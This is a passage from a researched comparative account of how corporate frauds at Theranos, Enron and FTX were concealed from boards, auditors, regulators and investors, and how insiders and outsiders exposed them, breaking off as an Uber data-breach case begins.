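Laboratory staff check a machine by running a control, a sample whose true value they already know. Erika Cheung, who worked with the Edison from October 2013 to April 2014, testified that about one control in four failed. BioPharma Dive reports that inspectors from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories, found that 29% of the Edison's control results fell outside the company's own limits. A laboratory should stop and fix the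 machine after a failed control, so a failure doesn't by itself mean that a patient got a wrong result. But CMS found that Theranos kept reporting results to patients after controls failed.

CMS also found "immediate jeopardy" to patients' health, but this was not a verdict on the Edison. In a statement that KQED published, Theranos pointed out that the finding concerned only haematology, not the whole laboratory. Fortune (2016) reported that 81 patients had received haematology results without adequate quality control over six months. The inspectors also found control failures on modified commercial machines. Because the laboratory was badly run in general, Holmes could blame its staff instead of her device.

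Kingshuk Das, whom she hired as laboratory director after the inspection, did not accept this. He told her that the Edisons had apparently not worked from the beginning, and that they had produced prostate results for women. In March 2016 Theranos voided all 50,000 to 60,000 patient results that the device had produced in 2014 and 2015. Nobody knows how many were wrong. When a grand jury demanded a working copy of the laboratory's database, Theranos handed over one that prosecutors could not open, and it decommissioned the original four days later.

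### Who knew which part

Theranos kept its staff apart from early on. In *Bad Blood* (2018), John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, describes how Elizabeth Holmes discouraged the engineers and chemists on an early device from talking to one another, so that only she saw the whole project. Employees signed confidentiality agreements, which the company's lawyers later invoked against people who talked.

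An investor, Partner Fund Management, sued Theranos and took depositions, or sworn interviews before trial. A court unsealed excerpts from 22 of them, in which former employees described a workplace ruled by secrecy and fear, as Bloomberg (2017) reported. Cheung said that executives often demanded that staff hide things from regulators, outside vendors and people who came for demonstrations.

Compartmentalization could not hide the machines from the people who ran them. Cheung loaded the samples and watched the controls fail. Adam Rosendorff, laboratory director from April 2013 to November 2014, knew which tests ran on which analyzer. But such staff were much less likely to know what Holmes told investors in private. In the winter of 2013, she told Partner Fund that Theranos made its own analyzers and did not use other companies' machines.

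Knowledge of the finances was divided in the same way. Theranos's controller, So Han Spivey, knew that the company had no revenue in 2012 and 2013. Holmes and Balwani told Brian Grossman of Partner Fund that work for the Department of Defense had brought in $200 million. The fraud was in the difference between what staff could see and what investors heard, and few people apart from Holmes and Balwani could compare the two.

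Theranos also rigged its demonstrations. Employees testified that they put important guests in a room with an Edison or a minilab, drew their blood and let them believe that the machine was testing it. The machine was running a "null protocol", a program that tested nothing, while staff took some of the samples to commercial analyzers. Walgreens executives saw a misleading demonstration in August 2013, a few weeks before their stores began offering the tests. Staff had to write the null protocol and carry the samples, so several employees below Holmes and Balwani must have known that the machine was not testing the blood, though some may have taken this for ordinary showmanship.

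Theranos showed regulators only part of its laboratory. When inspectors came in 2013, Holmes directed them along a route with only third-party machines, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office. Carreyrou writes that the Edisons were in a separate room downstairs, which staff called Normandy, and that Balwani told employees not to enter or leave it during the inspection. The inspectors could not have asked to see the room without knowing it existed.

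Laboratories must also pass proficiency tests, which are meant to check the quality of their work independently. Another laboratory director, Mark Pandori, testified that Theranos took these tests on third-party machines while it tested patients' samples on its own machines. As with Volkswagen's diesel cars, the official test did not measure what customers were getting. According to Morris (2017), in *Plaintiff*, investors suing Theranos alleged that it had also formed shell companies to buy commercial laboratory equipment covertly.

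Rosendorff's successor was in no position to object to any of this. Theranos gave the post to Balwani's dermatologist, Sunil Dhawan, who visited the laboratory twice and worked for the company for about ten hours in a year. His was the one post whose holder had a legal duty to look for problems, and CMS named him in its sanctions letter as responsible for all the deficiencies it had found.

### Warnings before the launch

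The earliest warnings reached a different board from the one that later became famous. Carreyrou reports that Avie Tevanian, a former head of software at Apple, joined as a director and questioned the company's revenue forecasts and repeated delays. He asked to see the contracts with drug companies that supposedly supported the forecasts, and was told that lawyers were still reviewing them. The chairman, Donald Lucas, then told him that Holmes wanted him to leave, and he resigned in late 2007.

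A few months later, in Carreyrou's account, the head of sales and the company's lawyer told a director that the forecasts were unrealistic. The directors met and decided to replace Holmes as chief executive. She talked them out of it in a meeting of about two hours, then fired both men. This account rests on Carreyrou's interviews, not on a court finding. If it is right, the board had once received bad news from staff and been ready to act on it, but everyone who stayed had then seen the men who reported it lose their jobs.

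Outsiders had evidence at about the same time. Drug companies tried the technology in 2008 and 2009 and were unimpressed. Pfizer found a Theranos report "not believable" and told Holmes it had no foreseeable use for the device. People at Schering-Plough found Holmes "cagey". The companies stopped doing business with Theranos and had no particular reason to warn anyone else.

Their silence helped Holmes. In April 2010 she sent Walgreens reports she described as independent, from Pfizer, Schering-Plough and GlaxoSmithKline. Theranos had written them, and Holmes admitted at trial that she had added the companies' logos herself. She was still sending such reports to investors in 2014. Daniel Mosley, one of those investors, described the supposed Pfizer study as the most extensive evidence that the technology was reliable, though a call to Pfizer could have exposed it at any time in those four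 years.

When Theranos launched at Walgreens in September 2013, it had not validated any assay for patients on any version of its device. Surekha Gangakhedkar, a long-serving scientist, testified about faults that recurred from version to version. Several scientists resigned because they did not want unreliable machines testing real patients. Holmes answered their concerns by saying she had made a promise to the customer and had little choice. The resignations were a clear protest, but they also left the company without some of the people who best understood the problem.

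### How it came out

Early in 2014 Tyler Shultz, a young employee, took his doubts about the Edison to Holmes. His grandfather George Shultz, a former secretary of state, sat on her board. Tyler later testified that Holmes had overstated the technology to George to gain a "business advantage". According to Carreyrou, Tyler told his grandfather what he had seen, but George believed Holmes. Cheung left the company in April. Rosendorff and Holmes's brother also raised concerns with Holmes and Balwani. Rosendorff concluded that management cared more about publicity and fundraising than about patients, and he took steps to preserve evidence around the time he resigned in November.

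Together, these three people could have explained most of what was wrong, but none had yet gone public. Sceptics who had never worked at Theranos brought the story to the press. In Carreyrou's account, Adam Clapper, a pathologist in Missouri who blogged about his profession, read a magazine profile of Holmes in December 2014 and doubted her claims. He was soon in touch with other doubters, including Richard Fuisz, an inventor whom Theranos had sued over a patent. Early in 2015 Clapper passed the story to Carreyrou. By then, Fuisz's circle had made contact with Rosendorff.

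Clapper's working knowledge of blood tests was enough to raise suspicion without inside information. Others in the field had noticed that Theranos offered little to check. Teaching slides from LSU Health Sciences Center note that the company listed its prices openly but had published no peer-reviewed work on its technology. Expert doubt could not prove fraud, so Carreyrou needed people who had been in the laboratory.

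Holmes and Balwani learned of Carreyrou's investigation in the spring of 2015 and tried to find out who was talking to him. By May Balwani had named Tyler Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff to Holmes, who replied that she knew. She then threatened all three with lawsuits. Carreyrou describes two company lawyers waiting for Tyler Shultz at his grandfather's house with court papers, and puts the family's legal bills at more than $400,000. Holmes also tried to stop the article but failed, even though the newspaper's owner, Rupert Murdoch, had invested in Theranos. At trial she conceded that she had been "aggressive" and claimed to regret it.

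Threats like these make it riskier for former employees to speak, and a company can make them whether or not it would win in court. Here they came too late, because Carreyrou already had several sources who confirmed one another's accounts. His article, published on 15 October 2015, revealed the limits of the Edison and the company's reliance on commercial machines. Theranos had by then stopped using the Edison altogether, but Holmes claimed on live television that the device could run every test the company offered.

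Officials from CMS and the Food and Drug Administration had already made unannounced inspections in August and September. Cheung also wrote to federal regulators, saying she was ashamed of not having complained sooner. CMS sent Theranos a 121-page report in January 2016, and Holmes conceded at her trial that it confirmed what Cheung and Tyler Shultz had told her two years earlier. In July 2016 CMS imposed sanctions on Theranos and banned Holmes from the laboratory business for two years (FDAnews, *CMS Imposes Sanctions on Theranos; Bans CEO from Lab for Two Years*). Theranos closed its laboratory late that year and dissolved in 2018.

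How long the concealment lasted depends on the starting point, as it did at General Motors. The indictment dated the conspiracy against investors from 2010, which means it lasted between five and six years. Theranos hid its use of commercial machines to test Walgreens customers for only about two years. Pfizer's doubts and, if Carreyrou's account is right, Tevanian's questions came unusually early, before the period that prosecutors charged.

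### Whether the directors were deceived or did not ask

The mix of backgrounds on the board changed around the time of the launch. A chemical engineer, a pharmaceutical and biotech executive, and a financier left in 2013, according to the LSU slides, which draw on Wikipedia. Most of the directors who remained or joined were famous for diplomacy, politics or military command. They included Henry Kissinger and George Shultz, both former secretaries of state, the former defence secretary William Perry, General James Mattis and Admiral Gary Roughead. Bill Frist, a former senator, and William Foege, a former head of the Centers for Disease Control, had medical training, which is different from experience of running a blood laboratory.

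The evidence of what these directors knew comes from their own testimony, since the charges concerned investors and patients and no jury had to decide the question. George Shultz testified in 2017 that he had assumed the technology worked as claimed: "I didn't probe into it. It didn't occur to me." It is less clear what Roughead knew. Axios (2017) reported that both men had believed Theranos was running all its tests on its own technology. According to Bloomberg, Roughead knew that it sometimes used other companies' machines, but learned only from the press how extensively. Dark Daily reports that Mattis told Holmes's jury he and other directors were surprised to learn in 2015 that Theranos was using competitors' equipment.

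The best evidence that Holmes deceived her board is that she and Balwani lied to investors who did ask about the technology. In January 2014, Partner Fund sent them two pages of questions meant to establish exactly what the technology could do, and was told that it had no limitations. The fund's managing partner took a test at Walgreens and noticed that staff drew the blood from a vein. Holmes and Balwani falsely assured him that the test had still run on a Theranos device. These were professional investors with a lot of money at stake, and Holmes would probably have told the same lie to a retired admiral on her board who asked the same question.

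Deception does not explain the directors' conduct after October 2015, when the allegations were on the front page. Roughead testified that he still did not go to Holmes and "ask her directly" whether the system was viable. Axios reported that by 20 March 2017, about seventeen months later, the company had not commissioned an outside investigation. The published deposition passages were excerpts from a lawsuit, and Theranos called them a misleading version of the record. But witnesses seldom invent admissions that make them look negligent, so this part of the directors' testimony deserves more trust than their statements about what nobody told them.

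The directors' lack of expertise only partly explains why they did not question the company more closely. MedCity News argued that they were not equipped to understand the science and that management did not try to educate them, and a laboratory specialist on the board might have been as suspicious as Clapper was. But the directors did not need to know biochemistry to ask how many of the 200 tests ran on the company's own machine. George Shultz also had a better source than most directors have, a family member who worked with the device.

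The directors' more serious mistake was to rely on Holmes for nearly everything they knew. They could have learned more from Rosendorff, who had growing doubts during his nineteen months running the laboratory, from the controller, who knew there was no revenue, and from Walgreens, which was counting how often blood was drawn with a needle. Holmes was telling investors that the military had used the device to treat soldiers in battle. Mattis knew from his own career that this was false and could have corrected her at once if he had heard her say it.

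Even a director who found out would have had limited power. Holmes chaired the board at one stage and held majority voting control, so she could outvote all the other shareholders combined. She gave up that control only in 2018, in a settlement with the SEC in which she neither admitted nor denied its allegations. If Carreyrou is right, the board came close to removing her in 2008. Later directors could have resigned or gone to the authorities, but they could hardly have expected to win a fight with her inside the company.

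Deception is enough to explain what most of the directors believed until the autumn of 2015. It excuses George Shultz less, because he had heard from his grandson by then, and it excuses none of them after the article was published. When Holmes testified in her own defence, she pointed to the expertise of the directors and laboratory staff, according to Dark Daily, but two of those directors had already sworn that they never looked into the technology.

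### The verdicts and where the case stands

Holmes answered "I don't know" more than 600 times when SEC lawyers questioned her in 2017 (Dunn, Thompson and colleagues, 2019, *Ex-Theranos CEO Elizabeth Holmes says 'I don't know' 600-plus times*). At her trial she maintained that she had believed in the device, and her lawyers argued that Rosendorff's incompetence had hidden the laboratory's problems from her. In January 2022 the jury convicted her of conspiring to defraud investors and of three counts of wire fraud against them. It could not agree on three other investor counts and acquitted her on the counts concerning patients. Later that year a second jury convicted Balwani on all twelve counts, including those concerning patients.

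Juries convicted Holmes and Balwani of defrauding investors, and also convicted Balwani of defrauding patients. Judge Edward Davila sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155, and ordered them to repay $452 million.

On 24 February 2025 the appeals court upheld the convictions, sentences and repayment order in *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025). The judges agreed with the defendants that former laboratory directors had given expert opinions without the checks that expert witnesses must pass. They held that this made no difference, partly because the witnesses would have qualified as experts and partly because there was so much other evidence. The court refused to rehear the case and issued an amended opinion in December 2025. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear Balwani's appeal (Field, 2026, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*).

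Holmes is still in prison. In 2025 she asked President Trump to commute her sentence. In March 2026 Davila granted a separate motion and cut the sentence by a year, after a retroactive change to the sentencing guidelines. He wrote that the reduction "does not diminish the enormity of Holmes's crimes". She is due to move to a halfway house in Texas in August 2027 and to be released on 22 February 2030, according to Hindustan Times' *Theranos founder Elizabeth Holmes will soon move to halfway house* (2026).

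## Enron: what directors approved and what was kept from them

Enron, an energy trading company in Houston, was the seventh largest listed company in the United States when it filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. For four years it had used partnerships run by its own finance staff to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Enron's directors had approved the most important partnerships, knowing that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, would run them and make money from them. Most of the Theranos directors, by contrast, could say that nobody had told them how little the machine did.

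Two investigations in 2002 asked how much else the directors knew. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002) was written for Enron's own board and draws on lawyers' interviews with more than 65 people. The investigators could not compel anyone to talk, and Fastow and his subordinate Michael Kopper refused to answer most of their questions. Winokur had chaired the board's Finance Committee, so Powers and Troubh, who became directors only after the events, wrote the passages that judge the board without him. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2002) draws on subpoenaed documents and interviews with 13 directors, who all had the same lawyer.

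### How Enron hid a loss behind its own shares

In March 1998 Enron paid $10 million for 5.4 million shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet provider. Rhythms went public in April 1999, and by May the stake was worth about $300 million. Enron had agreed not to sell before the end of 1999. It counted every change in the stake's market value as profit or loss, so it had already reported the gain and would have to report a loss if the price fell.

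A company in this position normally buys a hedge, paying an outside firm to bear the loss. Enron's stake was so large and hard to sell that a commercial hedge would have been impossible or prohibitively expensive. Fastow offered to provide one through a partnership called LJM1, which had $1 million from him and $15 million from two investors linked to banks.

On 30 June 1999 Enron gave LJM1 3.4 million of its own shares, worth $276 million at market price. LJM1 could not sell most of them for four years, so the parties valued them at $168 million. LJM1 promised to pay Enron $64 million of this. It also put 1.6 million of the shares and $3.75 million in cash into a new entity, Swap Sub. For the remaining $104 million, Swap Sub gave Enron a put option, the right to sell Swap Sub the Rhythms shares for $56 each in June 2004.

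When Rhythms fell, the option became more valuable, and Enron could report the increase as a profit that cancelled its loss on the Rhythms shares. But Swap Sub had little to pay with except Enron's own stock. If Rhythms had ended up $20 below the option price, Swap Sub would have owed Enron $108 million. At Enron's June 1999 share price of about $81, Swap Sub's stock would have been worth $130 million, enough to pay. If Enron's share price had halved, Swap Sub could have paid only about $69 million. Enron still bore the risk, because it had supplied nearly all the assets that Swap Sub would use to pay it.

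The arrangement worked only if accountants treated Swap Sub as an outside company. Under the rules, an owner independent of Enron had to control the entity, invest at least 3% of its assets and keep that money at risk. Otherwise Enron had to consolidate Swap Sub, or include it in its own accounts, where any debt from Swap Sub to Enron would cancel out. Swap Sub owed an option valued at $104 million and owned about $84 million in cash and restricted shares, so it had no equity when it started. Enron nevertheless reported $95 million of after-tax income from the deal for 1999. It withdrew that income in November 2001, when it conceded that Swap Sub had never qualified.

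In 2000 Enron built four larger versions, called the Raptors, with outside money from Fastow's second partnership, LJM2. According to Powers and colleagues, the Raptors raised Enron's reported earnings by almost $1 billion over about a year. They failed when the investments and Enron's own shares lost value at the same time.

Enron used the 3% rule to hide debt as well. Since 1993 it had shared control of an investment partnership, JEDI, with the California public employees' pension fund, so it could leave JEDI's debt off its balance sheet. The fund sold its share in November 1997, and Enron needed another independent partner. It set up Chewco, with Kopper in charge. No outsider would invest the required 3%, about $11.5 million, so Barclays Bank lent nearly all of it under documents that let Enron call the loans equity. But Barclays demanded $6.6 million in cash as security. That part of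 the money was not at risk, so Chewco failed the 3% test, and JEDI therefore failed too. Enron should have reported another $711 million of debt for 1997.

### What the directors voted for

The board approved LJM1 on 28 June 1999, in a one-hour telephone meeting that also covered a stock split, a power plant in the Middle East and a new corporate jet. The Finance Committee had not reviewed the plan, and directors had received the papers by fax three days earlier. Enron's code of conduct barred employees from profiting from companies that did business with Enron, unless the chief executive decided that this did the company no harm. Kenneth Lay, the chairman and chief executive, had made that decision, and the board ratified it. Two directors later told senators that the board had only "applied" the code, but the slides shown to the board included a request for a waiver.

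In October 1999 the directors approved the LJM2 partnership. Fastow was so sure they would that his bankers released the sales document for investors the next day. A year later the directors approved a third partnership, which never became active. They also approved three of the four Raptors. In October 2000 managers gave the Finance Committee a chart showing that $27 billion of Enron's $60 billion in assets belonged to affiliates outside its accounts, and no director objected.

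The board set conditions on Enron's deals with LJM, but each reviewer could assume that someone else had looked more closely. The chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, and the chief risk officer, Richard Buy, had to approve every deal, and the Audit Committee had to review the deals each year. From October 2000, directors also believed that Jeffrey Skilling, Enron's president, was approving them, though he later testified that nobody had required him to. Causey and Buy checked procedure and some of the risks, but neither asked whether the deals were fair to Enron. At its annual reviews, the Audit Committee spent 15 to 30 minutes on a list that gave each deal's name, value and a brief description.

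### What they were not told

When the board's Executive Committee discussed Chewco by telephone on 5 November 1997, Fastow described it as unaffiliated with Enron. Kopper was on the call, but the minutes do not record that he would run Chewco. Fastow presented a diagram that showed $11 million of equity but not its source. Skilling, himself a director, believes he discussed Kopper's role with the board at some point. No other director the Powers team interviewed remembered this, and the team found no written record of it. Kopper and a friend eventually received more than $10 million from Enron on an investment of $125,000.

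Enron and Chewco had agreed on the $6.6 million deposit in a letter dated 30 December 1997. Vinson & Elkins, Enron's outside law firm, drafted it, and Kopper and an Enron officer signed it. The officer later claimed not to remember the matter, although other staff said people had discussed it openly at the time. The letter stayed in Enron's files for almost four years, and the secret lasted because nobody had reason to look for a letter about a reserve account. After the board asked about Chewco in late October 2001, staff and lawyers needed about two weeks to find the documents, take them to the auditor and announce a restatement.

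Enron may have had other side agreements promising the LJM partnerships that they would not lose money. In late 1999, Enron sold the partnerships interests in seven assets shortly before the end of a quarter, then bought back five of the seven. If Enron had promised to cover the partnerships' losses, these were not real sales. Powers and colleagues found some evidence of such promises in three cases but thought some of the repurchases could have innocent explanations. Fastow, who pleaded guilty to conspiracy in 2004, later testified in court that he had received such promises, but Skilling denied making any.

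Fastow also misled the board about his earnings. In June 1999 he told directors that he would not benefit from any rise in the value of the Enron shares held by LJM1. In May 2000 he told the Finance Committee that he spent three hours a week on LJM. The committee's papers projected an annual return of about 18% for LJM2, but that October LJM told its investors that it had made 69%.

Much of the profit came from ending the Rhythms deal in the spring of 2000. Rhythms stock had fallen, so Swap Sub should have owed Enron money, but Enron agreed to pay it $30 million. Fastow had secretly offered Kopper and four other employees a share. Fastow made $4.5 million in about two months on a $25,000 investment, and two of the employees made $1 million each on $5,800. The investigators found no evidence that the board heard of the $30 million payment.

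Directors apparently also did not learn of a transaction in March 2001 that let Enron avoid a charge of more than $500 million. Two Raptors could no longer cover what they owed, so Enron gave them more than $800 million of contracts for its own shares just before the quarter ended. Other employees said that Skilling approved this and kept important information about it from the board, which he denied. In *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, the Los Angeles Times quoted his spokeswoman as saying that he "was not involved in any improprieties".

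### The two reports against the minutes

Powers and Troubh concluded that managers had withheld important information, but that directors were still at fault for not demanding more. The Senate subcommittee found that directors had seen and ignored many warning signs over several years. All 13 directors rejected the criticism. Winokur testified that nobody could blame them for problems that others had concealed, and a lawyer for the board called the Senate report "very unfair", according to Time's *Enron's Board Games*.

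The minutes and meeting papers support the directors' account of Chewco, but the senators' account of the LJM partnerships and the Raptors. They plainly show the LJM partnerships' purpose and conflict of interest. The presentation for the first Raptor, in May 2000, listed "accounting scrutiny" as a risk. During the discussion, the corporate secretary noted, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility." A director who understood this knew that the hedge would change Enron's reported profits but leave Enron with the losses.

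Powers and Troubh thought many directors did not understand the Raptors. The subcommittee pointed out that the directors included a former accounting professor and several experienced investors. The minutes do not establish what the directors understood, but they show that nobody hid this risk from the committee.

Directors have always said they knew of only three Raptors. Management had not presented the fourth, confusingly named Raptor III, which depended on the value of a company Enron had created. But a list given to the Audit and Finance Committees in February 2001 included an item called "Raptors I, II, III, IV", so a director who read it closely could have learned that there was a fourth.

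The evidence is weaker for the subcommittee's statement that Arthur Andersen, Enron's external auditor, told the Audit Committee in February 1999 that some of the company's accounting practices "push limits". The minutes mention only a discussion of risk, and the handout rated several accounting issues as high-risk. The phrase "push limits" comes from a handwritten note by David Duncan, Andersen's lead partner for Enron, on a page that the directors didn't receive. Three years later, when Andersen was under indictment and had good reason to spread the blame, a lawyer for one of Duncan's colleagues confirmed that Duncan had conveyed the message. The Audit Committee's chairman did not recall hearing it.

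Both accounts are right about Fastow's pay. The Finance Committee asked for a review of his pay in October 2000. Charles LeMaistre, who chaired the Compensation Committee, twice asked Enron's senior pay officer for the outside income of all top executives. He didn't single out Fastow, to avoid gossip, and he gave up when he received no information.

A year later, after a newspaper had reported on Fastow's profits, LeMaistre and another director telephoned him and questioned him directly. Fastow truthfully told them he had made $45 million, and LeMaistre wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes. Fastow also told them, falsely, that no employee except himself and Kopper had benefited. The board put him on leave the next day.

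The directors could have learned some of this from documents outside the boardroom. LJM2's sales document named Kopper and another of Fastow's subordinates, Ben Glisan, as principals, and advertised their inside access to Enron. One director, Robert Belfer, received a copy in the post as a potential investor and threw it away unread. The board's open approval may have helped keep the rest hidden. An employee who came across an LJM deal had little reason to report it, because everyone knew the board had allowed Fastow to run the partnerships.

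### Staff who objected

The earliest recorded objection dates from late 1997, when an Enron employee was negotiating with Kopper over Chewco's share of JEDI's profits. Fastow, who supervised both men, told the employee that he was pushing too hard. The employee answered that his job was to get Enron the best terms, but the deal closed on the terms Kopper wanted.

Fastow had first planned to run Chewco himself, but lawyers told him that Enron would then have to disclose his role to shareholders. He put Kopper in his place, because Kopper was too junior for the disclosure rule to apply. The lawyers' advice was correct, but it made the arrangement harder to see.

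Vincent Kaminski, who led the group that priced complicated options, told investigators that he had advised Buy against the Rhythms deal in 1999. He objected to Fastow's conflict of interest, to terms that favoured LJM1, and to a hedge that depended on Enron's own shares. Buy did not recall the conversation. Early in 2000, the accounting staff asked Kaminski's group to examine Swap Sub, and the group calculated a 68% chance that Swap Sub would be unable to pay. The accountants told him they had already suspected this.

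In March 2000 the treasurer, Jeffrey McMahon, complained to Skilling that Fastow was pressuring employees who negotiated with LJM. Skilling disputed important parts of his account. McMahon had left the finance group by the middle of the year, and Glisan, who had worked on the deals, succeeded him. A year later Jordan Mintz, an in-house lawyer, wrote to Causey and Buy criticising the way Enron approved LJM deals. Mintz tried several times to get Skilling to sign the approval forms, without success.

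Each of these men understood a different part of the problem and took it to someone senior. McMahon did not go to Lay or the board, and neither of the two reports mentions Kaminski or Mintz approaching the directors. As at Volkswagen, the complaints went up the ordinary chain of command to executives who had approved the practice or were responsible for controlling it.

### The Watkins letter

Skilling resigned in August 2001, after six months as chief executive. The next day Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, wrote to Lay, who had returned as chief executive. She warned that Skilling's departure would "raise suspicions of accounting improprieties", and described problems with the Raptors and with the valuation of foreign assets. She also explained the Raptors to an Andersen partner who was not on the Enron audit team, and he passed a record of the conversation to Duncan.

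Watkins is the best-known Enron whistleblower, though she reported only to the company and its auditor. She had advised Lay not to use Vinson & Elkins for an inquiry, because the firm had worked on some of the deals. Lay and Enron's general counsel chose it anyway, and agreed that it would not re-examine Andersen's accounting, her main complaint. On 15 October the lawyers reported that the facts did not justify a wider investigation. Directors had heard of an anonymous employee's letter at a meeting early that month, and those the Senate subcommittee interviewed said they had left believing that Enron was on track.

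### What Andersen's partners told one another

Andersen's partners had doubts from the start. In May 1999 Benjamin Neuhausen, one of the firm's accounting specialists, wrote to Duncan that a venture run by the finance chief was a terrible idea, and asked why any director "in his or her right mind" would approve it. Duncan agreed and replied that Andersen would insist on the board's approval. The exchange later became an exhibit at Andersen's criminal trial. The directors told senators that they had relied on Andersen, so the auditor and the board had each treated the other's approval as a safeguard.

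Andersen put Enron in its highest risk category in both 1999 and 2000. On 5 February 2001, fourteen senior partners met to decide whether to keep it as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest, how much he earned from LJM, what the board thought of the deals, and how Andersen and Enron's managers were reporting them to the board. They decided to keep Enron. A week later, Andersen's lead partner told the Audit Committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosures about LJM and would approve the accounts without reservation. He could have been franker, because the committee had given Andersen the chance to speak without managers present.

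Andersen also had a financial interest, because Enron paid it $5.7 million for work on Chewco and LJM on top of the ordinary audit fees. It was therefore auditing deals it had helped to structure. Andersen later admitted that it had been wrong to treat Swap Sub as independent. It may have been deceived about Chewco, since its chief executive testified that nobody had told the firm about the $6.6 million deposit. Powers and colleagues could not confirm this, because Andersen showed them only some of its papers and did not let them speak to the staff who knew the details. Andersen collapsed in 2002, and economists later used its collapse as a natural experiment to study how much fraud auditors miss.

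### Outsiders who read the filings

The first outsiders with good evidence were LJM2's investors, about 50 institutions that included banks, a foundation and a teachers' pension fund. They had the October 1999 sales document and, a year later, a report of a 69% return. LJM dealt almost entirely with Enron, so these profits came at the expense of Enron's shareholders. The investors had no reason to complain because they were making money.

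Everyone else had only the public filings, which disclosed that the LJM partnerships existed and that a senior Enron officer ran them, but in language that Powers and colleagues called "obtuse". The annual filings for 1999 and 2000 also listed almost 3,000 related entities, about 600 of which shared one post office box in the Cayman Islands.

In September 2000 Jonathan Weil, a reporter for the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, wrote that Enron and other energy traders were reporting large profits based on their own estimates of future prices, which they had not yet received in cash. James Chanos, a short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls), saw the article and studied Enron's filings. He began betting against the shares that November and later suggested that Bethany McLean of *Fortune* look into the company. In March 2001 she wrote that Enron's accounts were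 opaque and questioned whether its shares were overpriced.

These three were not independent of one another, and none of them had found Chewco, which Enron had not disclosed. They had noticed that nobody could explain how Enron made its money. Like the road tests of Volkswagen's cars, that warning revealed a discrepancy but not its cause. The regulators, credit rating agencies and bank analysts could read the same filings but failed to expose the wrongdoing. The Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* recounts how a Senate committee later examined why they failed.

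### From Chewco to bankruptcy

| Event | Date | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|
| Start (Enron sets up Chewco) | November 1997 | |
| First internal objection (the negotiator) | late 1997 | within two months |
| First public warning (Weil's article) | September 2000 | 2 years 10 months |
| Exposure (Enron announces the restatement) | 8 November 2001 | 4 years |
| Bankruptcy | 2 December 2001 | 4 years 1 month |

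The LJM partnerships began later, in June 1999. Enron hid the losses and Fastow's profits for a little over two years, though it never hid that the partnerships existed. The first outside warning came in October 1999 at the earliest, if LJM2's investors count as outsiders who had a warning.

Enron collapsed mainly because prices fell. By September 2001 the Raptors could not be repaired any further, and Enron shut them down. On 16 October it announced an after-tax charge of $544 million and a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity. Articles in the *Wall Street Journal* over the next few days described Fastow's partnerships, and the SEC asked for information. Press reports about Chewco led the board to ask for the briefing that revealed the 1997 letter. Enron then added between $561 million and $711 million of debt to its accounts for each year from 1997 to 2000. Lenders and trading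 partners lost confidence, a planned merger failed, and the company was bankrupt within seven weeks of the October announcement.

Kopper pleaded guilty in 2002 and Fastow in 2004, so part of what the Powers team could only suspect has now been admitted. The Department of Justice published an affidavit supporting the original complaint against Fastow. The affidavit lists the Powers report among its sources, so the complaint was not independent confirmation of the report. In 2006 a jury in Houston convicted Lay and Skilling. Lay died before he could appeal, and the court set his conviction aside.

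## Five further cases, from a handful of insiders to thousands

Only a few people at Enron knew about the Chewco side letter, while dozens at Volkswagen understood the emissions software. The five companies below widen this range in both directions. At FTX, four executives knew where the customers' money had gone. At General Motors and Daihatsu, thousands of employees did work related to what was hidden, though far fewer understood it.

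### FTX: four executives and one line of code

FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange, started by Sam Bankman-Fried and Gary Wang in 2019, that held customers' money while they traded. Bankman-Fried also controlled Alameda Research, a trading firm with an account on the exchange. FTX's software normally sold off a customer's holdings before losses could push the account below zero. In July 2019 FTX's engineers added a setting called "allow negative", which exempted Alameda from this rule. Anything Alameda withdrew beyond its own balance came, in effect, from other customers. Wang testified at Bankman-Fried's trial that he later raised Alameda's credit limit to $65 billion on Bankman-Fried's instructions.

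Alameda also had a simpler way to get customers' money. Before FTX had its own bank account, customers wired dollars to accounts that Alameda controlled, and Alameda spent the money. By 2022 it owed FTX's customers about $8 billion.

On 9 November 2022, as FTX was collapsing, Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, admitted to her staff that Alameda had used FTX customers' money. Asked who had known, she named herself, Bankman-Fried, Wang and Nishad Singh, the head of engineering. Singh testified that he had learned the size of the shortfall only that September. Customers, investors and most of the staff knew nothing. FTX had hardly any board oversight. John Ray, who took over FTX in the bankruptcy, found that many of its companies had never held a board meeting.

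Other engineers could read the code that contained the exception, and a few people came close to the truth. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that staff at LedgerX, an exchange FTX had bought, found the exception in the spring of 2022 and told their boss, who raised it with Singh. In June Adam Yedidia, a developer and college friend of Bankman-Fried, noticed the $8 billion debt and asked him whether things were all right. Bankman-Fried answered that the company was no longer "bulletproof" but might be again within a few years. Yedidia testified that he trusted Bankman-Fried and kept working.

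Falling prices ended the secret, as they had at Enron. Alameda's lenders wanted their loans back in mid-2022, and it repaid them with customers' money. On 2 November the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, which consisted largely of a token that FTX had issued. Customers rushed to withdraw, FTX stopped paying on 8 November, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The concealment had lasted three years and three months, but it ended only nine days after the first public warning. Volkswagen kept its secret for eighteen months after the road tests because it could put off a suspicious regulator with explanations, which would not have satisfied FTX's customers, who wanted their money.

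In November 2023 a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on all seven counts. The judge sentenced him to 25 years, and he appealed. He maintained that he had not meant to steal from anyone. The other three pleaded guilty and testified against him in the hope of lighter sentences, so there is reason to be careful with their accounts of private conversations. The code is better evidence because witnesses cannot alter the dates in its change history.

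### Uber: the security chief who hid a breach

In September 2014 Uber learned that an outsider had found one of its access keys on a public website and used it to copy the names and licence numbers of about 50,000 drivers. Uber told the drivers and the authorities. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, then began investigating how the company protected data. In May 2015 the FTC formally demanded information about every breach from January 2014 until Uber had fully complied with the demand, so Uber had to report any new breach in that period.

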